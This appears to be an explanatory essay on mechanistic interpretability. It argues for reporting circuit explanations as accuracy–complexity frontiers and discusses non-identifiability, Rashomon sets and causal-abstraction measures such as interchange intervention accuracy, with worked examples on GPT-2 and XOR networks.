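# Reporting interpretability findings as accuracy–complexity frontiers

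## What a frontier report is and why it is proposed

Neural networks learn their internal procedures during training, and the people who build them mostly do not know what those procedures are. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Its researchers usually propose an explanation, which is a simpler description of how a network produces some behaviour. A paper normally presents one explanation for one behaviour, with evidence that it matches the network. An accuracy–complexity frontier report would list the best explanation found at each level of complexity, state how accurate each one is, and let the reader choose among them.

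### Circuits, features, probes and ablation

A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and the numbers it computes on the way are its activations. Explanations of how a network works use different units. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers say carries out a behaviour. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that they say stands for a concept, such as a language or a person's name. The most popular way of finding features is sparse dictionary learning, in which a small second network learns to rebuild the activations from a long list of directions, only a few of which may be active at once (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). A probe is a small model that learns to predict a chosen property from the activations. It can show that the activations contain information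 about the property, but the network may never use it.

Researchers find out what a network uses by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with a neutral or altered value, running the network again and seeing what changes. Setting the activation to zero is the simplest choice, but later components may depend on its usual average, and Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zeroing gave noisy results. They instead substituted the component's average over similar sentences, which removes what varies between sentences, such as which name appears, and keeps what is constant. To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains.

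The same paper makes a typical one-explanation claim about GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, the components that move information between words. In the task studied, indirect object identification, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Working backwards from the output, Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes, which covers 1.1% of the possible pairs of a head and a word position. They claim that the circuit implements a three-step algorithm in which some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name. Their evidence is the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and the wrong name. The full model averages 3.56, and the circuit alone comes within 0.46 of that, or 87% of the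 model's performance.

### Dominance and the frontier

Accuracy here means faithfulness, the field's usual term for how closely an explanation matches the network under a named test. It differs from task performance. GPT-2 small prefers the right name in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences, so a circuit that got all of them right would outperform the network but fail to match it on the other 0.7%. Complexity is the size of an explanation in a stated unit, such as heads, edges (connections between components) or the bits of a description length.

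Suppose one explanation has accuracy *a* and complexity *k*, and another has accuracy *a′* and complexity *k′*. The first dominates the second if *a* ≥ *a′* and *k* ≤ *k′*, and at least one of the two inequalities is strict. The accuracy–complexity frontier is the set of explanations that no known alternative dominates. Here is an invented example, with five circuits for one behaviour:

| Edges | Accuracy | Status | What a report of this circuit alone leaves out |
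|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | on the frontier | 40 more edges raise accuracy by 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.80 | on the frontier | 150 more edges reach 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.70 | dominated | another circuit of the same size reaches 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.93 | on the frontier | a quarter of the edges gives 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | on the frontier | a fifth of the edges gives 0.93 |

Only the 50-edge circuit with accuracy 0.70 drops out. The 10-edge circuit stays despite its poor score, because nothing as small does better.

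The four remaining circuits also show how many more edges it takes to improve accuracy. Between 10 and 50 edges, each extra hundredth of accuracy takes 1.6 more edges. Between 50 and 200 it takes about 11.5, and between 200 and 1,000 it takes 200. A researcher who publishes only the 200-edge circuit as the best compromise has in effect decided that a hundredth of accuracy is worth more than 11.5 edges and less than 200. That may be a sensible tradeoff, but someone reading about only one circuit can't see what the tradeoff was or which circuits the researcher would have chosen under a different one.

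Reporting the penalty per edge alongside a single circuit would not fully solve this problem, because a frontier can include circuits that no fixed penalty would select. If the best 50-edge circuit in the example had scored 0.60, no other circuit would dominate it, yet at any penalty per edge either the 10-edge or the 200-edge circuit would score better after the penalty. A reader who could use at most 50 edges would never learn about the 50-edge circuit.

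### Earlier work on sets of interpretations

Economists and engineers call an option Pareto-optimal if no other option dominates it, and two papers from formal verification have applied this idea to explanations of machine-learning models. *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (Torfah, Shah and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that returns a set of interpretations, where earlier tools returned one. Each interpretation is a decision diagram, a flowchart of simple questions that ends in a label. The program trades correctness (the share of sampled inputs on which the diagram agrees with the model) against an explainability score that rewards small diagrams and questions the user prefers.

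Their lead example is a module that decides whether an airplane taxiing along a runway can rely on its camera-based estimate of its position. Among the diagrams they found, one has correctness 0.61 and explainability 0.95, another 0.94 and 0.71, and a third 0.90 and 0.89. The third can be stated in one sentence: the plane can rely on the camera in the morning if it starts within 2.5 metres of the centreline, and at any hour if it starts within 0.5 metres. It is 0.04 less correct than the most correct of the three, but 0.18 more explainable. A tool with a single objective would have returned only one of these diagrams, depending on weights set in advance.

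Torfah and colleagues compute the set by translating the search into a logical formula. Its compulsory clauses define a valid diagram, and its optional clauses give weight to each sample the diagram gets right, each node it leaves unused, and each preferred question. A weighted MaxSAT solver, which satisfies all the compulsory clauses and as much optional weight as possible, then produces one Pareto-optimal diagram. No diagram can be better on both measures, and those worse on both can be ignored. This leaves two regions to search, one for diagrams that are more correct but less explainable, and one for the reverse. The program repeats the step in each region until it finds no new diagrams.

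On three test models, with about 350 samples each, this gave four to seven Pareto-optimal points. With a tighter error margin and 555 to 703 samples, it gave three to five. Some points on the first frontiers probably appeared only because of the particular sample. A frontier of circuits would have the same problem, since researchers also score circuits on a finite set of prompts.

The method is slow, taking up to 1,299 seconds for a single point with diagrams of at most seven nodes. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with the earlier one, gives up part of the guarantee to gain speed. Its method uses decision trees with fewer than six internal nodes and works in two phases. First, a Monte Carlo tree search grows trees one node at a time, completes them at random, scores them on both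 measures and keeps the best set so far. Then a logic solver takes each surviving tree and looks for another that dominates it by no more than a small margin. If the solver finds one, it replaces the original and the check runs again. A tree counts as locally Pareto-optimal when the solver finds no such replacement, though a much better tree could still lie outside the margin.

On the two benchmarks where the 2021 program finished within 20 minutes, the tree search alone found eight of the twelve Pareto-optimal points. In the airplane case, the solver then raised a tree's correctness from 0.916 to 0.918 at the same explainability score. On two larger benchmarks, the 2021 program returned nothing in the time allowed, while Joshi and colleagues obtained at least four trees for each and certified two of them.

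Both papers treat the model as a black box and compare only its outputs, so a tree that predicts those outputs well may have nothing to do with how the model computes them. Explaining a model with a circuit is a stronger claim, and there are far more possible circuits to search. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) uses a graph of GPT-2 small with 32,491 edges, and no solver can check every subset of them. A circuit frontier can therefore only be the best anyone has found so far, whereas the 2021 diagrams were proven optimal for their samples.

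Researchers who study circuits have begun to report accuracy together with complexity. *MechRL* (2026), which trains software agents to discover circuits, reports each circuit's faithfulness, its number of edges and the number of model runs needed to find it. The paper acknowledges that faithfulness and size trade off, then compares circuits at matched faithfulness, which amounts to reading the frontier at a single level of faithfulness. Kim (2025) used the term "Pareto frontier" in the title of a talk at a mechanistic interpretability workshop, *Towards a Pareto Frontier of Interpretability*.

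### The argument for frontier reporting

The case for reporting the frontier rests on five premises:

1. Several explanations fit the same network.
2. These explanations differ in accuracy and in complexity.
3. Researchers can measure accuracy and complexity well enough to compare them.
4. No single exchange rate between accuracy and complexity is correct for all uses.
5. A report of one explanation hides the choice that its authors made.

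If all five hold, researchers should publish the frontier and let readers decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Symbolic regression programs, which search for equations that fit data, already report results this way.

There is good evidence that several explanations can fit, at least for the task described above. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a subgraph that performs indirect object identification, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two subgraphs have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. Each picks the right name every time when everything outside it is set to zero. This test measures task performance, so it does not establish that either subgraph closely matches the full network's behavior, including its errors.

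The same pair shows a weakness in the proposal. The second subgraph has 131 more edges and scores no higher, so a strict frontier would drop it as dominated. Readers would then not learn that an almost entirely different set of connections also works. The 2021 program similarly keeps one interpretation for each pair of scores and discards any others that tie. A frontier shows the trade-off between accuracy and size, but it does not by itself reveal non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations pass the same tests equally well. A careful report would also have to list ties and near-ties.

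Explanations also differ in accuracy and size within a single study. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a "naïve" circuit that leaves out at least ten of those heads. The naïve circuit's average logit difference is within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's is off by 0.46. On number of heads and this one test, the naïve circuit dominates the one the paper proposes.

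Wang and colleagues had a reason to prefer the larger circuit. When they ablated all the heads that copy the name to the output, the model's performance fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over. The naïve circuit omits those backups, so it stops behaving like the model when the same heads are removed from both. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it continues to match the model under such removals. The larger circuit did better on this test when they removed heads at random or a class at a time. When they searched for the most damaging removals, both circuits failed about equally badly, and the larger one's mismatch reached 3.09, most of the original 3.56. Each circuit's place on a frontier therefore depends on which test measures accuracy, so a frontier report has to name the test.

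This makes measurement the weakest of the five premises. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of equal size from the same discovery method, and checks whether the one with the better faithfulness score also behaves better on data held back from the search. A common score based on the distance between output distributions ranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs in the wrong order, depending on the method. With that error rate, a difference between 0.55 and 0.93 would still hold in most cases, but there is little reason to trust a difference between 0.93 and 0.97. Frontier points therefore need error bars, and neighbouring points may not be distinguishable.

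*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) treats faithfulness as relative to an error measure that the interpreter picks, and regards complexity as harder still because it depends on the interpreter's frame of reference and has no universal metric. For example, one of the studies above counts heads and another counts edges, so 26 heads and 1,158 edges can't be plotted on a common axis. Comparisons are safe only between results that use the same unit and the same test, which is enough for a frontier from a single study but not for merging the frontiers of different papers.

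The premise about exchange rates is easier to defend. Someone looking for a first idea of how a behaviour works may be well served by a 50-edge circuit that scores 0.80, while someone checking for a rare failure may want the 1,000-edge circuit and still worry about the missing 0.03. Torfah and colleagues argue that explainability scores only approximate what users want, and that the user should therefore make the final choice. They also prove that if a rule for combining the two scores always prefers more correctness and more explainability, other things being equal, the best scores under that rule are on the frontier. A reader with such preferences can therefore find their best option on the frontier, whatever their exchange rate. The guarantee does not cover a reader who cares about something that neither axis measures, such as completeness.

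Mahale measured how much a published claim can depend on choices the reader never sees. He ran circuit discovery on the indirect object task under thousands of combinations of defensible settings and converted each resulting circuit into a standard statement about the model. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. Of the two most common statements, one placed the behaviour in early layers and the other in late layers. Circuit size accounts for a good part of the disagreement, which fell to 27.1% when he fixed size and removed it from the statement. A frontier would show the choice of size, but not the other settings, such as the method of ablation, that cause the remaining disagreement. The study covers one model and one task.

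The rival view is that a network performs each task by a single mechanism, or very nearly so. Chen and colleagues call this assumption the functional anisotropy hypothesis and reject it. If it is true, the researcher's job is to find and report that mechanism, and the other entries on a frontier are either parts of it or copies with unnecessary components added.

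## Whether a network has one correct explanation

The first premise of the argument for frontier reporting is that several explanations fit the same network. One way this can happen is that the explanations differ in detail. A 10-edge circuit and a 200-edge circuit may both describe a behaviour, with the larger one matching the network more closely. A reader can accept the smaller circuit as a rough account and the larger as a detailed one. The most detailed explanation is the circuit itself, which *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out is always a perfectly faithful interpretation but a useless one.

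Two 50-edge circuits may be equally accurate but run through different components. This problem, called non-identifiability, gives the reader two conflicting answers about which components produce the behaviour.

Two tied circuits both belong to the frontier because neither dominates the other. But they have the same accuracy and complexity, so a plot shows them as one point, and readers can see the tie only if the report lists the circuits separately.

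### How ties arise

The logic function "exclusive or" (XOR) outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Three simple gates can compute it in several ways. Recipe A computes "*a* or *b*" and "not both", then outputs 1 if both results are 1. Recipe B computes "*a* but not *b*" and "*b* but not *a*", then outputs 1 if either result is 1.

| Inputs *a*, *b* | A: *a* or *b* | A: not both | B: *a* but not *b* | B: *b* but not *a* | Output of both recipes |
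|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both recipes are always right and both use three gates, so they tie on accuracy and complexity. They differ in their intermediate values, which are the same for 0,1 and 1,0 in recipe A, and the same for 0,0 and 1,1 in recipe B. Nobody could tell from the outputs which recipe a network uses. Looking at the intermediate values might settle it, but a network with spare neurons could compute all four of them, which would be consistent with both recipes.

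Even a single set of neurons can have several interpretations. An activation is a number, and the researcher decides which values count as 1. A neuron that computes "*a* or *b*" when high activation means 1 computes "neither *a* nor *b*" when high activation means 0. The researcher can then adjust the description of the next gate so that the whole explanation still holds.

### Exhaustive searches in small networks

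Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) write in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the most systematic evidence of non-identifiability comes from Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025). That team trained networks on Boolean functions, which take and return only 0s and 1s. The networks were small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations and test each one against the field's usual criteria.

They followed two strategies. In "where-then-what", the researcher first finds a circuit and then works out which algorithm it implements. In "what-then-where", the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for activations that behave as its variables should when someone intervenes on them. The explanation could fail to be unique at two stages of each strategy, and it failed at all four:

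| Strategy | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Where-then-what | Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour with zero error |
| Where-then-what | A single circuit had several valid interpretations |
| What-then-where | Several algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network |
| What-then-where | A single algorithm matched more than one part of the network's activations |

The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by a team that includes Méloux, reports that many incompatible circuits remained even after the team selected for both faithfulness and minimal size. So even the point on a frontier that marks the smallest perfect circuit can represent many circuits. The searches also found incompatible explanations for networks with random weights, so an explanation can pass these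 tests without describing anything the network learned.

### Why input–output tests cannot choose

The "Which Circuit is it?" series (2026), by the LessWrong author unruly abstractions, follows one such case through a sequence of harder tests. The author trained a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each to compute XOR, then checked every subcircuit. Several gave the right answer on all four inputs. Some of these had different graphs but the same number of edges, so they tie exactly on accuracy and edge count.

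The first tests compared the two best candidates, numbered 34 and 44, by their outputs alone, and did not separate them. Adding noise to the inputs made every subcircuit disagree with the full network some of the time. Number 34 agreed with the network's final answers more often than number 44, but its raw scores seemed to follow the network's less closely on one of the four inputs. Inputs far outside the training range, such as 0,10 in place of 0,1, did not separate the two either. When the network was retrained without noise in its training data, the two kinds of test gave conflicting results. Number 44 held up better under noise than a third candidate, number 47, but number 47 did better on the distant inputs.

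Testing a wider range of inputs can expose a bad candidate, but some wider range always remains untested. Even comparing outputs on every possible input could not distinguish two subcircuits that compute the same function in different ways, as the two XOR recipes do.

Interventions on the network's interior did better. When the author changed neurons that the full network and the subcircuit share, subcircuit 34 tracked the network slightly more closely than subcircuit 44. The author then swapped activations between a normal run and a corrupted one. Several subcircuits scored perfectly on whether they could restore or destroy the right answer. Only subcircuit 34 scored best when the author also tested whether the rest of the network could produce the answer without the subcircuit, and whether corrupting the rest would spoil the answer.

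That settled which neurons to include but not which connections between them, because every version of number 34 had the same scores whichever connections it included. Stronger tests reduced the ambiguity but didn't remove it, even in a network with only four hidden neurons.

### Evidence from language models

Toy networks might exaggerate the problem, since a Boolean function of two inputs offers few cases for telling explanations apart. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for tied explanations in three pretrained language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate step is Simba, and the answer is Scar.

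For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a simpler question about the intermediate step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer to the correct one. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. The smallest subsets that changed the preference had one to eight neurons, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it on their own.

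These ties were much more common when the model had been unsure. Separate subsets worked in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's initial preference for the right answer was weak, and in 4 of the 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the exact split means little, but the pattern makes sense because many sets of neurons can change an answer that needs only a small push. Some ties therefore reflect an easy test. Changing an answer is also a weaker result than reproducing a behaviour, so these subsets are not rival circuits in the full sense.

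Makou and colleagues asked whether whole circuits that look different also work differently. In their main task, a model reads five words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and should then produce the target. They kept the task the same but drew the words from four bands, from rarer to more common, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They used five language models from the public Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. An automated search called ACDC deleted each edge whose removal barely changed the model's output. They ran it three times per condition on each model, which produced 75 circuits.

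To decide how aggressively to prune, the team plotted a frontier of circuit size against distance from the full model's output, then chose one setting per model. The circuits found at that setting still varied widely. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined edges, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. The team found this variation only by repeating the search, because the frontier could not have shown it.

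Differences in edges do not necessarily mean that the models handle rare and common words by different routes. Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all five conditions and added those that appeared for only one, to test whether the added edges helped mainly in that condition. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 there and by 0.733 in the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. In the smallest model, 81% did. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common core and a full circuit in every model but the smallest.

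The team also swapped activations between inputs from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time, and whether the two inputs came from the same band made almost no difference. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement again found circuits that had different edges but transferred well between bands.

Finding no difference in function could mean the tests were too weak to detect one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue, the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The same procedure then found circuits whose rule-specific parts gave no benefit on the other rule. So the tests can detect two separate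 routes in a small model built to have them, although partial differences in a pretrained model would be harder to find.

The phrase "one mechanism" in the paper's title goes somewhat further than the evidence. Makou and colleagues show directly that the search is unstable and that different small subgraphs can perform the same function. They also consider the possibility that the model contains several independent pathways, each sufficient by itself. Their results are consistent with this but do not establish it, and they say that only targeted ablation of multiple circuits could establish it.

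Other results are harder to interpret as different descriptions of one mechanism. Chen and colleagues found two subgraphs for indirect object identification that share very few edges, though their search penalised overlap. Mahale calls findings like those of Makou and colleagues the strongest objection to his work on conflicting claims, but replies that the circuits in his study are not functionally interchangeable.

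The first premise is therefore well supported if an explanation is a list of components and connections, but less so if it is the algorithm those components carry out. Méloux and colleagues found several valid algorithms for the same small network, but the Pythia results suggest that in larger models many different sets of connections may correspond to one algorithm.

### Three responses and their costs

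**Demand stronger tests.** *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a precise version of this response. Suppose a researcher wants an explanation *e*, from some permitted class, to answer questions *q* about the network, such as what it would output if a given neuron were set to zero. The error of the explanation is its average error over those questions:

*L*(*e*) = average over *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, answer that *e* predicts)

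Here *D* measures how far apart two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one member of the class has the lowest *L*, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. If some explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only remove other explanations from the set of perfect ones.

Better tests do expose bad explanations. In a separate experiment on questions about capital cities, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to zero, which cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. This would normally count as good evidence that the selected neurons matter to the answer, but replacing their values with those from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal, and there was no evidence that it was related to the particular city.

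A lenient test can also score explanations as equal when a stricter test would separate them. Many studies of circuits keep every outgoing connection of any component that contributes an edge. When Makou and colleagues scored the common core this way, its accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.99, depending on the model. When they kept only the edges the search had selected, it was between 0.12 and 0.62. In the largest model the two scores differed by 0.85, so the lenient test could make a fragment of a circuit look like nearly the whole circuit.

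Stronger tests require more data and computing, and may still not give a unique answer. Researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish two redundant pathways. They can also narrow the class of permitted explanations, for instance by preferring simpler ones, but if two pathways are mirror images of each other, any criterion that treats them alike will rank them equally.

One response is to accept a class of equivalent explanations. The researcher reports what the tied circuits have in common and treats the remaining differences as unimportant. Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This gives a single readable result and works well if the circuits are interchangeable.

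But researchers have to demonstrate that equivalence, and they can do so only for the conditions they test. The smallest accuracy advantage that Makou and colleagues' transfer test could reliably detect was about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The test also could not show whether two bands use the same edge at different word positions. Circuits that are equivalent for one purpose may differ for another. If a developer wants to disable a behaviour by removing components, it matters a great deal whether a second route would keep the behaviour going.

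Researchers should report all the explanations that perform nearly as well as the best one. Statisticians call such a set of models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In the notation above, the set contains every *e* for which *L*(*e*) ≤ *L*min + *ε*, where *L*min is the lowest error in the class and *ε* is a tolerance the researcher chooses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly recommends that when the evidence does not single out one explanation, researchers report the class of equally good ones or, in practice, a confidence set.

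Frontier reporting can include the set of explanations that are nearly as accurate as the best one at each level of complexity. A report might show that the best 50-edge circuit scores 0.80, that six others of that size score at least 0.79, and that the main computation happens in the early layers in some of these circuits and in the late layers in others.

Yavuz could test every subset because each group had only 12 neurons, and the results hold only for those neurons. A whole language model has too many edges for an exhaustive search, and even if someone could list all the good circuits, the list would be too long to read. The choice of *ε* also affects how many explanations appear to be tied, so the report has to state it.

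Researchers can still sample the set by repeating a search or, as Chen and colleagues did, by penalising it for reusing edges. Either method gives only a minimum number of alternatives, because a search that finds none does not prove that none exist. Repetition also takes a lot of compute. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to extract their circuits from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and they recommend at least five runs per condition for models with a billion or more.

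## Measuring accuracy with causal abstraction

The two XOR recipes always give the same outputs, so a researcher who wants to know which one a network follows has to look at the intermediate values. Causal abstraction tests claims about those values. The researcher writes down an algorithm, states which parts of the network hold its intermediate values, changes those parts, and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions can serve as the accuracy axis of a frontier.

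### Algorithms and networks as causal models

A causal model is a list of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. Programs, logic circuits and neural networks all fit this description. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule, and leaves the other rules unchanged. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses interventions to define when a system carries out a computation. Interventions on the system must have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm, under a fixed translation between the two.

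One of their examples is a logic circuit with four binary inputs. It checks whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two results match. In a small network that does the same task, one hidden unit computes max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and another computes max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). Both units are zero when the first two inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive when they differ. The pair therefore corresponds to the variable "the first two are equal", and the translation only has to check whether the two units have the same value. The network's next layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

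In larger networks, a variable rarely has its own dedicated neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to each variable of the algorithm. The map must be reversible because the network can continue its computation only from activations in the original coordinates. The simplest map leaves the activations unchanged and assigns whole neurons to variables. A linear map rotates the activations, so a variable can correspond to a direction that involves many neurons. A non-linear map can also bend and stretch them.

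### One swap by hand

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The task *X* + *Y* + *Z* has 1,000 possible inputs, and the model gets all of them right. One algorithm it might follow computes *P* = *X* + *Y* and then outputs *P* + *Z*.

The test for this is an interchange intervention, which gives a variable the value it would have had on a different input. Researchers call the input under test the base and the input that supplies the new value the source. Take 2 + 5 + 1 as the base and 6 + 3 + 9 as the source. In the algorithm, *P* is 7 on the base and 9 on the source, so putting the source's value into the base gives 9 + 1 = 10. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network:

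1. Run the source through the network and record the coordinates aligned with *P*.
2. Run the base up to the same layer and replace its coordinates for *P* with the recorded ones.
3. Undo the alignment map, let the remaining layers run, and read the answer.

If the network answers 10, the swap succeeds. An answer of 8, the base's ordinary sum, would mean that those coordinates made no difference. Other algorithms predict other answers for the same pair:

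| What *P* stands for | *P* on the source | Rest of the calculation | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X* | 6 | 6 + 5 + 1 | 12 |
| *Y* | 3 | 2 + 3 + 1 | 6 |
| *Z* | 9 | 2 + 5 + 9 | 16 |
| *X* + *Y* | 9 | 9 + 1 | 10 |
| *Y* + *Z* | 12 | 2 + 12 | 14 |
| *X* + *Z* | 15 | 15 + 5 | 20 |
| *X* + *Y* + *Z* | 18 | none | 18 |

Not every pair separates the algorithms this well. With 4 + 2 + 8 as the base and 3 + 9 + 7 as the source, *X* + *Y* and *Y* + *Z* both predict 20. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree:

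IIA = (1 / |*D*|) × Σ 1[*N*(*b*, *s*) = *A*(*b*, *s*)], summed over the pairs (*b*, *s*) in *D*

Here *D* is the set of base and source pairs, *N*(*b*, *s*) is the network's answer after the swap, and *A*(*b*, *s*) is the algorithm's. The bracket equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. An IIA of 0.70 means that the answers matched on 70% of the swaps.

### Searching for the alignment

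Nobody knows in advance which coordinates hold *P*. Distributed alignment search finds them by training. The researcher picks a layer and a number of dimensions *k*, and a swap then changes the base's activations as follows:

*h*(new) = *h*(base) + *RR*ᵀ(*h*(source) − *h*(base))

The *k* columns of *R* are perpendicular unit vectors. Multiplying the difference by *RR*ᵀ keeps only the part along those vectors, so the rest of the base's activations don't change. The search performs many swaps and adjusts *R* to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's predictions, while the network's weights stay fixed.

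The choice of *k* matters because more directions give the search more freedom. Pîslar and colleagues tried 64, 128 and 256 dimensions and found similar results with each. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses a version that learns the number of dimensions along with the directions. It also gives the usual reading of the score, that a high IIA means the network faithfully implements the proposed algorithm. On the more limited reading in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), the search establishes agreement across a set of input pairs under one kind of intervention, but doesn't show what would have happened in an individual case with everything else fixed.

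### A third quantity, strength

Pîslar and colleagues ran the search for every row of the table above at each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. Up to layer 4, they could find *X*, *Y* and *Z* separately, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could find only the complete sum. In between, the accuracies changed gradually. *X* + *Y* was more accurate than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so *X* is already available when it processes *Y*, but *Z* is not. None of the partial sums was fully accurate at any of these layers.

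Such middling scores are hard to interpret. If 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm might be mostly right, or it might be a misleading account of a network that does something else. Earlier researchers had looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeds, but that rule rejects a set after a single failure.

The algorithm in the last row of the table, where *P* is the whole sum, had perfect IIA at every layer. Swapping in *P* only swaps in the source's answer, and the algorithm doesn't describe how the network reached that answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model. It is also at least as simple as any of its rivals, so it dominates every algorithm that is less than perfectly accurate. A frontier that plotted only IIA against simplicity could therefore lead readers to choose an explanation with no content.

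Their remedy is to measure how much an explanation claims. They let different inputs follow different algorithms. For example, a combined model might add *X* and *Y* first when *X* is at most 3, add *Y* and *Z* first when *X* is between 4 and 6, and use the trivial model for the rest. The strength of a combined model is the share of inputs that get a non-trivial account:

strength = 1 − (inputs left to the trivial model) / (all inputs)

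To build these combinations, a program first computes every swap between every two inputs for each algorithm. Two inputs score 1 if the swap works in both directions, 0.5 if it works in one, and 0 if it works in neither. For each algorithm, the program starts with the inputs that have the most successful swaps and keeps adding inputs as long as the average score stays above a chosen level of IIA. It assigns the largest resulting set of inputs to the algorithm that covers it, then repeats the process on the remaining inputs. Inputs that no algorithm can cover go to the trivial model. Because the procedure is greedy, it may miss a stronger combination.

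The researchers repeated this at IIA levels of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1. At layer 7 on the addition task, combined models covered more inputs than single ones at levels of 0.9 and above, but the difference disappeared at 0.8.

Their second task was Boolean logic. Each prompt applies "and" or "or" to two truth values, with an optional "not" before each value and before the whole expression, which makes 64 possible inputs. A model could evaluate the inside of the expression first and then apply the outer "not". It could also use De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inward, so that "not (*a* and *b*)" becomes "(not *a*) or (not *b*)". Pîslar and colleagues tested intermediate values from both methods at layer 10:

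| Account of layer 10 | IIA | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial model | 1 | 0 |
| Single algorithms | 1 | about 50% or less |
| First truth value before and after its own "not", combined | 1 | 75% |
| First value's "not", combined with that value after both its own and the outer "not" | 1 | 88% |
| All single and combined models | 0.8 | 100% |

A reader who saw only the results at 0.8 would conclude that all these explanations are equally good. At perfect accuracy, one of them covers 88% of the inputs, while its parts cover less than half each. This is a good case for reporting several levels of accuracy, although the evidence comes from one small model and two toy tasks. There is also reason for some caution about the Boolean scores. The answer is always true or false, so an unrelated swap would often agree with the algorithm by chance. The alignments had 256 dimensions for a task with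 only 64 inputs. The training set had 4,096 examples, as many as there are ordered pairs of inputs, so many of the swaps in the final test had probably appeared in training.

Strength and complexity are different quantities, although stronger explanations often need more parts. A single algorithm that covers every input has full strength and can be very simple. A combined model gains strength by adding algorithms, but it also needs a record of which inputs follow which algorithm. With two algorithms and the trivial model, listing the assignments takes up to 101 bits for 64 inputs (64 × log₂ 3) and up to 1,585 bits for 1,000 inputs. A short rule such as "*X* is at most 3" would take far fewer bits, but the greedy program does not search for one. A frontier report that uses IIA should therefore give accuracy, complexity and strength, and call an explanation dominated only if another is at least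 as good on all three.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) sorts inputs in a similar way. It connects two inputs only when swaps between them succeed in both directions, then looks for groups in which at least 98% of the possible connections exist. The algorithm explains inputs outside these groups poorly. Unlike an average score, a list of these poorly explained inputs also shows readers which ones to investigate next.

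### Flexible maps can fit any algorithm

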